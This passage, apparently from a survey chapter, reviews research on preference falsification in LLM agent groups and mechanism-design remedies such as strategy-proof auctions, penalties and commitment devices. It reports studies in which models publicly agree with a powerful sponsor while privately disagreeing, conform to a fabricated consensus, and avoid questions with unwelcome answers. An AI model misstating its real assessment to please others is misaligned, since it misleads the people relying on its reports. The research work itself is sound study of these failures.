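The false agreement lasts only if c is at least 8/9. Just above that rate, five sixths of the group keep asking for a trip that nobody wants. If c falls slightly below 8/9, honest statements gradually become common enough for "stay" to win a majority, and then everyone admits to preferring it. As with the residents and their manager, a small change in willingness to speak can reverse what the whole group says.

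A false agreement becomes real when agents internalize it. If c is 0.9 and half of those who withhold their preference come to want the trip each round, only about 6% still want to stay at home after five rounds. Whether this group has made a mistake is debatable, since most of its members now want to go. The mistake is clearer when an agent represents someone else. If a traveller wants a quiet room and other agents persuade hers to prefer a sea view, her agent no longer represents her preference, which hasn't changed.

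Ye and colleagues' earlier model also needs no correct answer, and its opinions can lie anywhere between two extremes, say from 0 for the left wall to 1 for the right. In each round, a person's new private opinion mixes their original opinion with a weighted average of their current private opinion and the opinions others express. The weight on that average is λ, the person's openness to influence. The opinion they express mixes their private opinion, with weight φ, and the average opinion that others expressed in the previous round. A high φ means they resist pressure to conform.

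The researchers applied this to Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which one person said which of three lines matched another line after seven accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. Asch found that some people stuck to the right answer, some came to believe the wrong one, and others gave the wrong answer in public but privately remained sure of the right one. The model reproduces all three outcomes. The table uses illustrative values, with 1 for certainty in the right answer and 0 for certainty that it is wrong. The person gives equal weight to their own opinion and the others'.

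| Type of person | Openness λ | Resistance φ | Final private belief | Final public statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| changes their belief | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| changes only their statement | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.11 |

This shows that the model can describe Asch's results, but it doesn't test the model, because Ye and colleagues chose the ranges of λ and φ to fit his descriptions of the participants.

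In this model, people's expressed opinions always end up closer together than their private ones, provided that they started out disagreeing and are neither completely open to influence nor immune to pressure. In a simulation with 18 people, the final range was 0.16 for expressed opinions and 0.35 for private ones. If everyone responds to the average opinion of the whole group and has the same resistance to pressure, φ = 0.1, the private range is at least ten times the expressed one. An outsider could use such a bound to estimate hidden disagreement, but the bound is much weaker when people differ in how far they resist pressure. In the simulation, it guaranteed only that the private range was at least 0.163.

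The two models differ on sudden change. In Ye and colleagues' model, people's final opinions don't depend on what they first say in public, and a small change in resistance has only a small effect on the outcome. It therefore cannot produce the collapse that Kuran describes. Mansuri and colleagues' agents respond to whichever answer has a majority, so one extra honest statement may have no effect or may change the majority. *The evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (2024) describes other models that have thresholds too, where pluralistic ignorance appears once the pressure to conform is strong enough. When the pressure is weaker, people who are easily influenced may come to hold the public opinion themselves.

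## Measured gaps between public and private positions in language-model groups

When people hide what they want, others may not find out until the group's agreement has collapsed. Researchers can detect hidden preferences sooner in language models by asking for private answers, as Mansuri and colleagues did. An agent sees the transcript so far and answers the same question twice, once for the other agents and once in private. Only the public reply enters the conversation, so the private question doesn't affect what happens next.

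### What a private answer measures

A private answer is a second output from the same model under a different prompt. Comparing it with the public answer shows only whether an audience changes what the model writes, and doesn't prove what the model believes. The words "off the record" are also a cue, because in the human writing that models learn from, people who speak in confidence often admit to doubts. A model playing a nervous employee may therefore produce a confession because that fits the scene. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats off-the-record replies only as outputs to compare with public ones.

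A model can answer the same question differently each time, so gaps can also arise by chance, and a gap means little without a baseline. When Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues gave agents a questionnaire in public and in private, the two scores differed on 35.8% of items even when the agents had no special reason to hide anything.

The cleanest comparison of private and public answers gives the model the same information for both and changes only who will see the reply. Not every experiment does this. In a task where agents pooled documents, Mansuri and colleagues asked for a private line and a public line in a single reply, which suggests to the model that the two may differ. Other researchers collect the private answer before the agent hears from anyone else, or compare the answer to a direct private question with what the agent says in free conversation, so the gaps they measure reflect more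 than the change of audience. Software also keeps the private answers out of the conversation, so these experiments don't test whether agents would accidentally reveal them, as many negotiators did with their secrets.

### When agreement is socially useful

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues ran 750 conversations, each between two copies of one of ten models. They used three scenarios:

- A junior scientist and a senior coauthor decide whether to submit a paper before finishing every experiment.
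- A manager and a senior leader decide whether to promote someone the leader is sponsoring.
- The policy director of an environmental group and the chair of its coalition decide whether to endorse a climate bill with weak enforcement.

The two roles in each scenario lean in opposite directions. Nobody told the agents to agree, persuade or win.

Some conversations included only these roles. In others, the researchers added a fact that made it useful for the junior agent to agree. For example, the manager's prompt might state that the senior leader had secured the manager's promotion or would soon help decide the next one. In a third set, the added fact supported the junior agent's own leaning, such as the fact that a rival team had published first the last time the scientist waited. In each of five rounds, both agents gave an off-the-record decision and then a public one, briefly explaining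 each.

With no added fact, the junior agent's two decisions differed in 2.8% of rounds. They differed in 0.5% when the fact supported its own leaning and in 39.9% when agreement was useful. The senior agent's decisions almost always matched. Therefore, neither the off-the-record prompt nor extra background was enough to produce a large gap. In one version, the prompt warned the manager that it could look bad to oppose the leader or to support a candidate who later failed. Gaps remained rare, so social pressure seems to matter mainly when it favours one side.

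The models varied widely. The table covers the conversations in which agreement was useful. "Agreed" means the junior agent chose the option the senior agent publicly supported.

| Model | Public and private decisions differed | Agreed in public | Agreed in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 98% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 78% | 75% | 9% |
| GLM-5 | 68% | 83% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 77% | 20% |
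| Qwen 3.5 397B | 23% | 30% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 11% | 17% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17% | 25% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15% | 41% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 25% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 23% | 17% |

A small gap between public and private positions doesn't mean that a model resisted the pressure. When the senior agent would have power over the junior agent's future, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's public and private decisions never differed, but it agreed in a third of rounds. Across all ten models, public agreement rose from about 2% without an added fact to 49% when agreement was useful, while private agreement rose from about 3% to 18%. An agent that owes its job to a sponsor, for example, still has that fact in its prompt when it answers privately.

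The published rates imply that the junior agent agreed only in public in about nine out of ten gaps, and only in private in the rest. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, agreed more often in private (27% of rounds) than in public (11%) when its future was at stake. The overall figure of 39.9% includes both kinds of gap, so it slightly overstates how often public statements exaggerated agreement.

Some agents named the pressure on them in their private explanations. In one promotion case, a manager played by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first opposed the candidate both publicly and privately. From the second round on, it supported the promotion publicly but still opposed it privately. It wrote privately that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum" and honour its sponsor's influence, although the evidence was still insufficient. In another case, in all five rounds, DeepSeek V3.2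 publicly endorsed the climate bill as a tactical step but privately rejected it. It cited the same weak enforcement both publicly and privately.

Public and private explanations diverged, as did the decisions. After the researchers removed the stated decisions, a separate language model compared the remaining text and classed 19.4% of pairs as contradictory when agreement was useful, compared with 2.1% at baseline. The increase was smaller in the questionnaires, where public and private scores fell on opposite sides of neutral for 6.6% of items, up from 2.6% at baseline.

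This is the clearest evidence that an audience changes what language models announce, but it comes from only three scripted scenarios. The standard error of 1.3 percentage points on the main figure also appears to treat all rounds as independent, although rounds in the same conversation tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Following a consensus that nobody recorded

Agents may also follow a group view that the group's members don't privately hold, which is called pluralistic ignorance. Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Consensus*, tried to create it with PHANTOM-BENCH, a benchmark of 480 scenarios about matters such as hiring, workplace safety and content moderation. In each scenario, four copies of a model choose to proceed, block, or send the case for review. The facts support one of these choices.

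In one scenario, a bank is considering a $5 million transfer through several new anonymous digital wallets. The client has filed its paperwork but explained the route only vaguely, so the right choice is further review. Each agent first decided alone. It then read comments attributed to the other agents, such as a remark that the client had supplied all the required documents. The comments hinted that approval might be fine but didn't recommend it. The agent then made what the prompt called its public decision and estimated what the others privately believed.

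The experimenters, not the other agents, prepared these comments in advance, with help from a language model, to make a particular wrong choice look popular.

Accuracy fell for all nine models, by 12.7 to 47.8 percentage points. The experimenters also ran two controls, one in which the comments were neutral remarks about weighing the evidence carefully, and one in which agents read only that most of the others supported the wrong choice. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for six of the models.

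| Model | Alone | After ambiguous comments | After neutral comments | After a stated majority | After seeing others' private decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6 | 61.2 | 75.2 | 65.5 | 78.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1 | 57.9 | 81.1 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 73.1 | 42.1 | 77.1 | 49.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.0 | 29.2 | 72.8 | 26.1 | 77.1 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 63.7 | 47.0 | 68.0 | 33.1 | 62.0 |
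| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 59.8 | 57.2 | 34.6 | 56.1 |

Individual errors often spread to the group. In 47.3% of scenarios with Qwen 2.5 7B, at least three of the four agents were right on their own, but at most one was right after reading the comments. The figure was 9.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least affected model on this measure.

The neutral comments barely lowered most models' performance, so extra text alone doesn't explain the losses. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, which did slightly worse after neutral comments than after ambiguous ones, so its errors may have little to do with an imagined consensus.

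For six of the nine models, ambiguous comments reduced accuracy more than a stated majority did, possibly because the comments contained arguments about the case and the statement about the majority did not. Agents also didn't always move to the choice that the comments favoured. When Qwen 2.5 32B's agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one, about half picked the third option. The comments may have confused these agents or persuaded them that the case was less clear, rather than making them try to fit in.

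Agents misjudged what the others privately believed in 56% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Random guesses among three choices would be wrong about 67% of the time. But the experimenters had designed the agents' comments to be misleading, and they prompted agents to base their estimates only on those comments. Even an agent that interpreted the comments well would often have been wrong, so the high error rate doesn't show that models are bad at judging what others think.

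The gap between private and public accuracy is also hard to interpret. Agents gave their private decisions before they saw the comments and were not asked for another private decision afterwards. Only the label "public" in the prompt suggested that anyone would read the public decision. Agents that changed their decision may have changed it privately too. The experiment shows that ambiguous comments can lead agents to abandon a correct judgement, but not that agents publicly gave decisions they privately disagreed with.

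Showing each agent the others' recorded private decisions brought most models' accuracy back to within two percentage points of its starting level. With seven of the nine models, at least 88% of the agents that the comments had turned from right to wrong recovered. The rate was 82% with Mistral Nemo 12B and 62% with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's overall accuracy fell further, from 59.8% to 56.1%.

Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that the private decisions could help by correcting an agent's view of the group or by supplying useful answers. The prompt also labeled them the others' "true private decisions", which may have made them more persuasive. If the four copies, each right 78% of the time, had made independent mistakes, an agent following the majority of the other three would have been right about 88% of the time. Accuracy instead returned to roughly its original level, which suggests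 that the copies made many of the same mistakes.

### Private acceptance without public endorsement

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Believed but Not Said* that public statements understated agreement in group discussions of factual questions. Ten agents running on the same model spent 16 rounds discussing a question such as who wrote the novel *The Kraken Wakes*. In some groups, one or three agents had instructions to keep asserting a false answer, in this case Muriel Spark instead of John Wyndham. After every round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents the question, and a language model classified both the private answers and the public messages.

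Across six models, only 0.6% of ordinary agents ended with the false answer when nobody was promoting it. One persistent agent raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. In the groups with three, ordinary agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in 19.7%. When an agent's private answer was false, its public message was most often one of the following:

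- ignoring the claim (36.6%)
- endorsing it (34.3%)
- hedging (21.2%)
- rejecting it (7.4%).

Agents that privately gave the true answer almost never endorsed the false one, but they rejected it in only 61.9% of their turns. The rest of the time they hedged or said nothing about it, as did many of the agents that had accepted the false answer.

The researchers told agents to answer the private question using both their own knowledge and the discussion, so some could have been summarizing what the group had said. When the researchers asked again for the answer each agent believed to be correct, 86.4% of the false answers stayed false. Timing doesn't explain the gap either. The researchers took the private answer after the public message, but in 87.7% of turns with a false answer after the round, the agent had already given that answer before the round.

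The size of the gap is less certain. Ordinary agents were told to chat naturally, compare views and ask questions, so they could take part without giving an answer. Huang and colleagues also note that their judge could miss implicit endorsements. But agents with the true private answer often took a clear public position, so the free-form chat alone doesn't explain the silence of agents with a false one.

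### Why the gaps point in different directions

| | Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues | Sheshanarayana and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents decided | matters of judgement with no correct answer | cases with a correct action | factual questions |
| Incentive to agree publicly | career or political advantage | none stated | none stated |
| When agents gave the private answer | just before the public one, with the same transcript | before they saw any comments | after every round |
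| Form of the public answer | one of two decisions, with a reason | one of three decisions | free conversation |
| What public statements did | mostly overstated agreement | unclear | understated agreement |

The most likely explanation for the opposite results is that the agents faced different incentives and kinds of evidence. The junior agents had a reason to please a powerful colleague, and they had to start every public reply with a decision, so they couldn't avoid the issue. Their role also gave them reasons to disagree, which the colleague's power did not refute. In the factual discussions, agents may have treated repetition as evidence, which could change their private answers. They gained nothing by agreeing and could easily avoid committing to a position. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation remains a guess.

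Differences between the models don't seem to explain it. GPT-OSS-120B, which took part in both experiments, had one of the smallest gaps when agreement was socially useful, but it ended the factual discussions with the highest rate of false private answers. A model that rarely misstates its position for social reasons may still be easy to persuade of something false.

The workplace and political scenarios come closest to testing preferences, while PHANTOM-BENCH and the factual discussions test judgements. Two agents could know the same facts about the climate bill and still weigh unity and enforcement differently. But the agents had written roles rather than a ranking of outcomes, and some of their disagreement concerned facts, such as whether a candidate was ready for promotion. None of these experiments shows how often an agent with an explicit private ranking would announce a different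 one just to fit in.

### Updating trust from a transcript

Most agents see only what others say publicly. A senior agent might treat public agreement as a sign of shared preferences, as Isabella does when she applies the full-match rule. But the rates published by Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues imply that, when agreement was useful, a junior agent who agreed publicly also agreed privately only 27% of the time. The senior agent would therefore usually move a junior agent up its reliability order for agreement that was only public. The figure ranged from 4% with Grok 4 to 68% with GPT-OSS-120B, so the same public agreement would warrant very different trust updates depending on the model.

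Public disagreement was more reliable. When a junior agent disagreed publicly, it also disagreed privately 91% of the time. A statement that goes against the speaker's apparent interests deserves more weight. The senior agents could have given it that weight, because their prompts described the same history or future power over the junior agent. An outsider with only the transcript might not know that the manager owed the leader a promotion.

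In the factual discussions, half of the ordinary agents' turns reflected acceptance of the false claim, but only a fifth endorsed it publicly. Counting endorsements would therefore underestimate acceptance, and applying the same discount to them would lower the estimate further. Roughly two in five of the messages that did not endorse the claim came from agents that gave the false answer privately, so the lack of an endorsement was poor evidence of dissent.

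Agreement between agents can mislead a listener even when it is sincere. If agents make independent mistakes, comparing their answers can reveal which ones judge well, but these agents influenced one another. An agent that did not hold the false answer had a 9% chance of adopting it in the next round if no other ordinary agent held it, and a 66% chance if at least five did. A listener that raised its trust in each agent for agreeing with the others would count the same false claim several times.

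## Ways to make announced preferences trustworthy

A transcript rarely shows whether an agent's announced preference matches its private one. Whoever sets the rules of an interaction can make announcements more trustworthy by changing the reward for lying, the penalty for it, or how much agents have to disclose. The right change depends on why agents lie, since lying to get a better price calls for a different remedy than lying to avoid a quarrel.

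### Rules that make honesty the best choice

A second-price auction, in which the winner pays only the second-highest bid, rewards honest bidding. Suppose an agent bids for a block of hotel rooms that is worth 50 to it. The table shows what it gains from three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding 45 | Gain from bidding 50 | Gain from bidding 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
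| 47 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 55 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The agent's bid determines whether it wins, but not what it pays. Bidding below its true value of 50 can only make it miss a profitable purchase, and bidding above 50 can only make it buy at a loss. Bidding the true value is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. Economists call a rule with this property *strategy-proof*.

The agent also has to trust the auctioneer. A seller who sees the bids can invent a rival bid of 49 and take nearly all of the agent's gain, or remember the bid of 50 and use it in the next negotiation.

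Language models don't always find the best bid. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four older models bid in second-price auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. All four bid too low on average, by $0.50 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to $5.30 (Gemma 3 27B). In their written plans, the models most often aimed to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. The models did better in an *ascending clock* auction, where the price rises in steps and each bidder only decides whether to stay in. Their average shortfall in that format was $0.10 to $1.20.

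Explaining the rule also helped. Telling models in the prompt that a bid determines whether they win, but not what they pay, reduced the average error in sealed bids from $3.20 to $1.95. None of the 600 plans they then wrote repeated this point, so a model's stated reasons don't reliably show whether the rule is working. More capable models already bid close to their true values.

Bids can be dishonest even when the outcome is efficient. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two models each bid in 30 runs under the same strategy-proof rule. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so once and otherwise bid from 75 to 100. The outcome was efficient in all 60 runs.

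The *revelation principle*, which Myerson and Satterthwaite used for bargaining, extends honest reporting well beyond this auction. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. If there are two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, each bids half its value in equilibrium. A program could instead ask both for their values and submit half of each as a bid. The bidders would then have no reason to understate their values, because the program already bids less than they report. A bidder with a value of 80 who reports it wins 80% of the time and gains 40 with each win, for an average gain of 32. Reporting 60 or 100 would reduce the average to 30.

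Honesty is the best choice here only if the other bidder is honest too, whereas in a second-price auction it is best whatever the other bidder does. The principle also creates no new gains, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on bargaining still holds.

### Votes over three or more options

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a limit on voting rules that pick a winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, either one voter always decides the result or some voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

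Suppose five friends each vote for one of three hotels, and ties go to the hotel that comes first alphabetically. Two vote for the Aurora and two for the Bellevue. The fifth likes the Castle best and the Aurora least. If she votes honestly, the Aurora wins the tie, so she does better to vote for the Bellevue, which then wins three to two.

The theorem doesn't imply that such opportunities are common or easy to spot. The fifth friend had to know how the others would vote, and they give her that information if they all announce their preferences before voting.

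Designers can escape the theorem by using chance or by limiting the kinds of preferences voters may have. If the group draws one ballot at random, everyone should vote honestly, but the least popular hotel may win. The group can do better when the options lie on a line and each person wants the result as close as possible to their own ideal. Suppose three travellers must agree on a nightly budget, and their ideals are 100, 140 and 200 euros. If they take the average, the third traveller can announce 360 and get 200. If they take the middle figure, they get 140, and she can't raise it by exaggerating.

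None of this would have stopped Ken from lying about the Monet, because he lied to avoid a quarrel with Isabella. A majority vote between two walls is already strategy-proof, but a strategy-proof rule removes the incentive to lie only for agents who care only about the result. When agents also care what others think of their votes, the group needs to keep the votes secret.

### Signals and penalties

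A booking site's claim that it shares its customers' interests is cheap talk. It carries weight only if the site backs it up in a way that is worthwhile for honest sites and not for dishonest ones. Let c be the cost of a signal and B the benefit of being believed, with subscripts H for honest sites and D for dishonest ones. Only honest sites send the signal if

c_H < B_H and c_D > B_D.

For example, a site might promise to pay a penalty P to any guest whose room doesn't match its description. Suppose an honest site would have to pay on 10% of bookings and a dishonest one on 50%, and being believed is worth 10 euros per booking to either. The promise would cost the honest site an average of 0.1P per booking and the dishonest one 0.5P, so only the honest site would gain from making it if P is between 20 and 100 euros.

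This stops working if dishonest sites gain too much from being believed. If they gain 30 euros per booking, P must exceed 60. If they gain 60, P must exceed 120, but honest sites would no longer find the promise worthwhile. A flat fee for a badge of honesty is worse, because it costs both kinds of site the same. If dishonest sites gain 30 euros per booking and honest ones gain 10, only the dishonest sites would pay a fee of 20 euros per booking.

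Penalties also need someone to judge the complaints and collect the money. Even then, the guarantee only makes it expensive for the site to act on the wrong preference. That may be all the traveller needs, though it doesn't show which preference the site actually holds.

Repeated dealing can also deter misleading announcements, with lost business as the penalty. Suppose a site earns 10 euros from each honest booking, or 30 from a misleading one, after which the customer never returns. If an honestly treated customer comes back each time with probability q, the site can expect to earn 10/(1 − q) euros from that customer by staying honest. That is at least 30 euros only if q is two thirds or more. The penalty is also weaker for a site that can reopen under a new name.

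Repeated dealing does not rule out all exploitation either. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) models a seller whose cost of honouring buyers' trust is private. Each time a high-cost seller profits by exploiting a buyer, it reveals information about its cost, which makes later exploitation harder. Yet in some equilibria, such sellers can exploit buyers repeatedly without losing the advantage of their private information.

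Agents also need to notice when someone cheats. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) considers firms that repeatedly decide whether to share security information. Patient firms sustain cooperation more easily if they all see the same evidence about who has complied. If each sees only its own evidence, they may have to share what they observed, and those reports must be believable too.

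### Disclosure tied to commitments

Some agents would tell the truth if they didn't expect others to exploit it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that reveal private information only to others that have committed to using it in an agreed way.

In their example, two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and country 2 accepts or goes to war. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. Suppose the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.2 if weak. If country 1 thinks country 2 has a 25% chance of being strong, its best offer is a tenth of the territory. A weak country 2 accepts this offer, but a strong one fights.

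Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find a weak point in its defences. Suppose a sneak attack there would raise country 1's payoff by 0.05 and lower country 2's by 0.2. Country 1 won't attempt one without knowing where the weak point is, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. The table shows what happens if country 2 is strong.

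| | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection, and war | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Inspection without a commitment | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Inspection after a commitment to an 80–20 split and no attack | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Without a commitment, a strong country 2 prefers war to inspection, because inspection also reveals something that country 1 can exploit. Unravelling therefore fails even though disclosure is verifiable and free. With the commitment, both sides do better than in a war.

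DiGiovanni and Clifton model such commitments as devices that can respond to one another. Each agent submits a device that checks which devices the others have submitted. If all the others match the agreement, the device discloses its agent's type (the agent's private information) and carries out the agreed plan. If one agent has submitted a different device, the other devices do not disclose their agents' types to that agent, and they punish it.

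They prove that such devices can support a very wide range of outcomes in equilibrium. The outcome must be feasible, and each agent, knowing its own type, must expect at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it without revealing their information to it. All efficient outcomes that meet these conditions are attainable. A weak country 2 would gain by passing for a strong one and collecting 80% of the territory, but it can't, because it can disclose only its true type. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit doesn't apply here because it concerns traders who can lie about their values.

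The assumptions are demanding. Disclosures must be verifiable, commitments must bind, and devices must be able to recognize one another. Agents must also start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is and have a source of randomness they all trust.

A device that cooperates only with exact copies would reject another that behaves identically but has different code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also design a program that simulates the other agents' programs and cooperates if they would cooperate. To stop these simulations from nesting forever, the program has a small probability ε at each level of cooperating without completing its checks. A cheating agent can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff if ε is 0.01.

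In practice, an agent would have to prove that the code it shows is the code it runs, and showing the code might reveal information the agent wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box, which deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything another agent refused to disclose. They say that neither human institutions nor AI systems currently have the abilities their result requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that making agents reveal their commitment strategies or source code may be impractical. Even agents with the required abilities could fail to agree on which efficient deal to choose.

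Simpler commitments can still help. If a hotel publishes a binding price before a traveller says anything, her agent can reveal how much she wants the room without raising the price.

### Checking announcements against choices

Observers can also compare what an agent says it prefers with what it chooses. Several studies have found gaps between the two in language models, though a gap can mean different things.

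In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models for a general principle and then had them choose in specific cases. GPT-4.1's stated principle was that sacrificing one life to save five is morally acceptable. In the specific cases, it chose to have a self-driving car swerve to hit one pedestrian instead of five, but not to hit two instead of five. Across 23 principles, the share of answers favouring a principle differed between general questions and specific cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

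Some of these gaps are not contradictions. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save five has not promised to sacrifice two. Another general question asked whether people put looks before money when choosing partners, which is about people rather than the model's own preference.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) also found substantial gaps between stated values and chosen actions in six models. For example, one model rejected "social power" as a value for a health scenario in Nigeria, but picked the action that expressed it. The gaps varied by value, culture and topic.

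The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract and then choose between actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They ranked the values from each set of answers and measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relationship.

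When models had to pick a side every time, agreement between their answers to the abstract comparisons and their choices in the dilemmas varied widely. When they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons, they did so in 48% to 100% of cases. Excluding those answers made the remaining ones match the models' choices much better. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, agreement rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few firm choices remained to build a reliable ranking.

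A model forced to name a preference may announce one it barely holds. Its later choices will then look inconsistent even though it had no firm preference to hide. Reminding models of their own stated rankings before the dilemmas didn't reliably bring their choices closer to those rankings, and with Claude models it widened the gap.

These studies all use hypothetical choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a model loses nothing by choosing one answer over another in an imaginary case, so they made 20 models carry out the tasks the models chose. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect implies that, given two otherwise similar questions, a model would pick the one with the unwelcome answer only about one time in seven. More capable models chose more consistently, although the order of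 the options strongly influenced several models.

An assistant that avoids unwelcome truths might still announce that it values honesty, so choices of this kind could reveal what an announcement would not. But the experiment didn't separately ask models for their general preferences, so it doesn't measure a gap between what they say they prefer and what they choose. Wang and colleagues also mention that Zhou and Ackerman tried to motivate models by offering them things they preferred, which had no reliable effect on performance. A penalty meant to keep an agent honest may therefore need to fall on the company that runs it.

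People's announced preferences can also be poor guides to their choices even when they don't intend to mislead. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants described their preferences to an AI system in a written prompt or let it see their past choices. The system correctly predicted 74% of their later choices from past choices and 71% from prompts. A traveller's agent might therefore represent her better if it looked at her previous bookings as well as her instructions.

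A single mismatch between an agent's announced preferences and its choices is weak evidence of lying. Suppose one agent in ten is misreporting. If honest agents contradict their announcements 35% of the time and misreporting agents do so 60% of the time, one mismatch raises the probability of misreporting from 10% to 16%. Five independent mismatches raise it to 62%. An agent that expects such checks can also act out its false preferences, like the poacher who imitated another type. Choices with real consequences deserve more weight because faking them does more harm to the agent's own interests.

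### Revealing less

A group can collect preferences privately before discussion and publish only the totals. This removes the main reason for preference falsification, unless the totals reveal who said what, as they may in a small group. If Ken and John secretly vote for the left wall and Isabella for the right, she can tell from the totals how they both voted. Ken may foresee this and lie on his ballot too.

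In *Phantom Consensus*, publishing each agent's private answers helped most of the agents. But agents that expect their private answers to be published have the same reasons to misstate them as they do in open discussion.

Totals are also little help in deciding whom to trust. If ten residents split six to four and one of the six learns only the totals, the chance that any particular neighbour agrees with her is 5/9, or 56%. She has learned what the group wants but has hardly any reason to change her reliability order. With open announcements, she would learn each neighbour's stated position, but some of those statements might be false.

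Coarse disclosure involves a similar trade-off. It limited extraction in some of the simulated markets, but gives agents less to compare. If two agents with unrelated tastes each rank five hotels, their rankings have a 1 in 120 chance of matching. If each names only its favourite, the chance is 1 in 5. Agreement on a favourite is therefore much weaker evidence of shared taste than agreement on a full ranking.

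A rule can hide a sensitive figure and still encourage honesty, as the ascending clock auction does. The winner never reveals its limit, only that it was willing to stay in when the last rival left. But an agent's honesty is harder to check when it reveals less. Zhu and colleagues also had models act as students applying to four schools. Some submitted a full ranking, while others answered questions such as whether a certain school was their favourite of those left. The recorded rankings from the second method contained no errors, partly because a student placed after one answer had ranked no schools against each other. But when the researchers checked the individual decisions, they found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had got 16 of 194 wrong.

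*Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) shows that in simple communication games where the listener has only two possible actions, such as booking or not booking, limiting what the listener sees can help it as much as committing in advance to how it will respond. A hotel that can't make a binding promise might therefore still get useful information by agreeing to see only a summary.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers the speaker's side, in cases where a fully informed listener would take all the gains. By choosing what to show, a speaker with verifiable evidence can achieve virtually the same results as an intermediary who controls the information. But she may also end up worse off than if she had no evidence to show, depending on which equilibrium she and the listener reach.

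A mediator can use each agent's exact preferences without passing them on to the others. In the ten-model study, a mediator with exact values came close to the best possible trades. But the agents have to trust the mediator with everything they were hiding from each other, so a booking platform that earns commission would be a poor choice.

A neutral mediator could also preserve some of the evidence that privacy removes. It could compare each agent's announcements with its later choices and publish only a reliability score. The traveller's agent would then have some evidence of how far to trust the booking site without seeing its commission contract. But the score, like any record of past conduct, would be a poor guide once the site's incentives changed.
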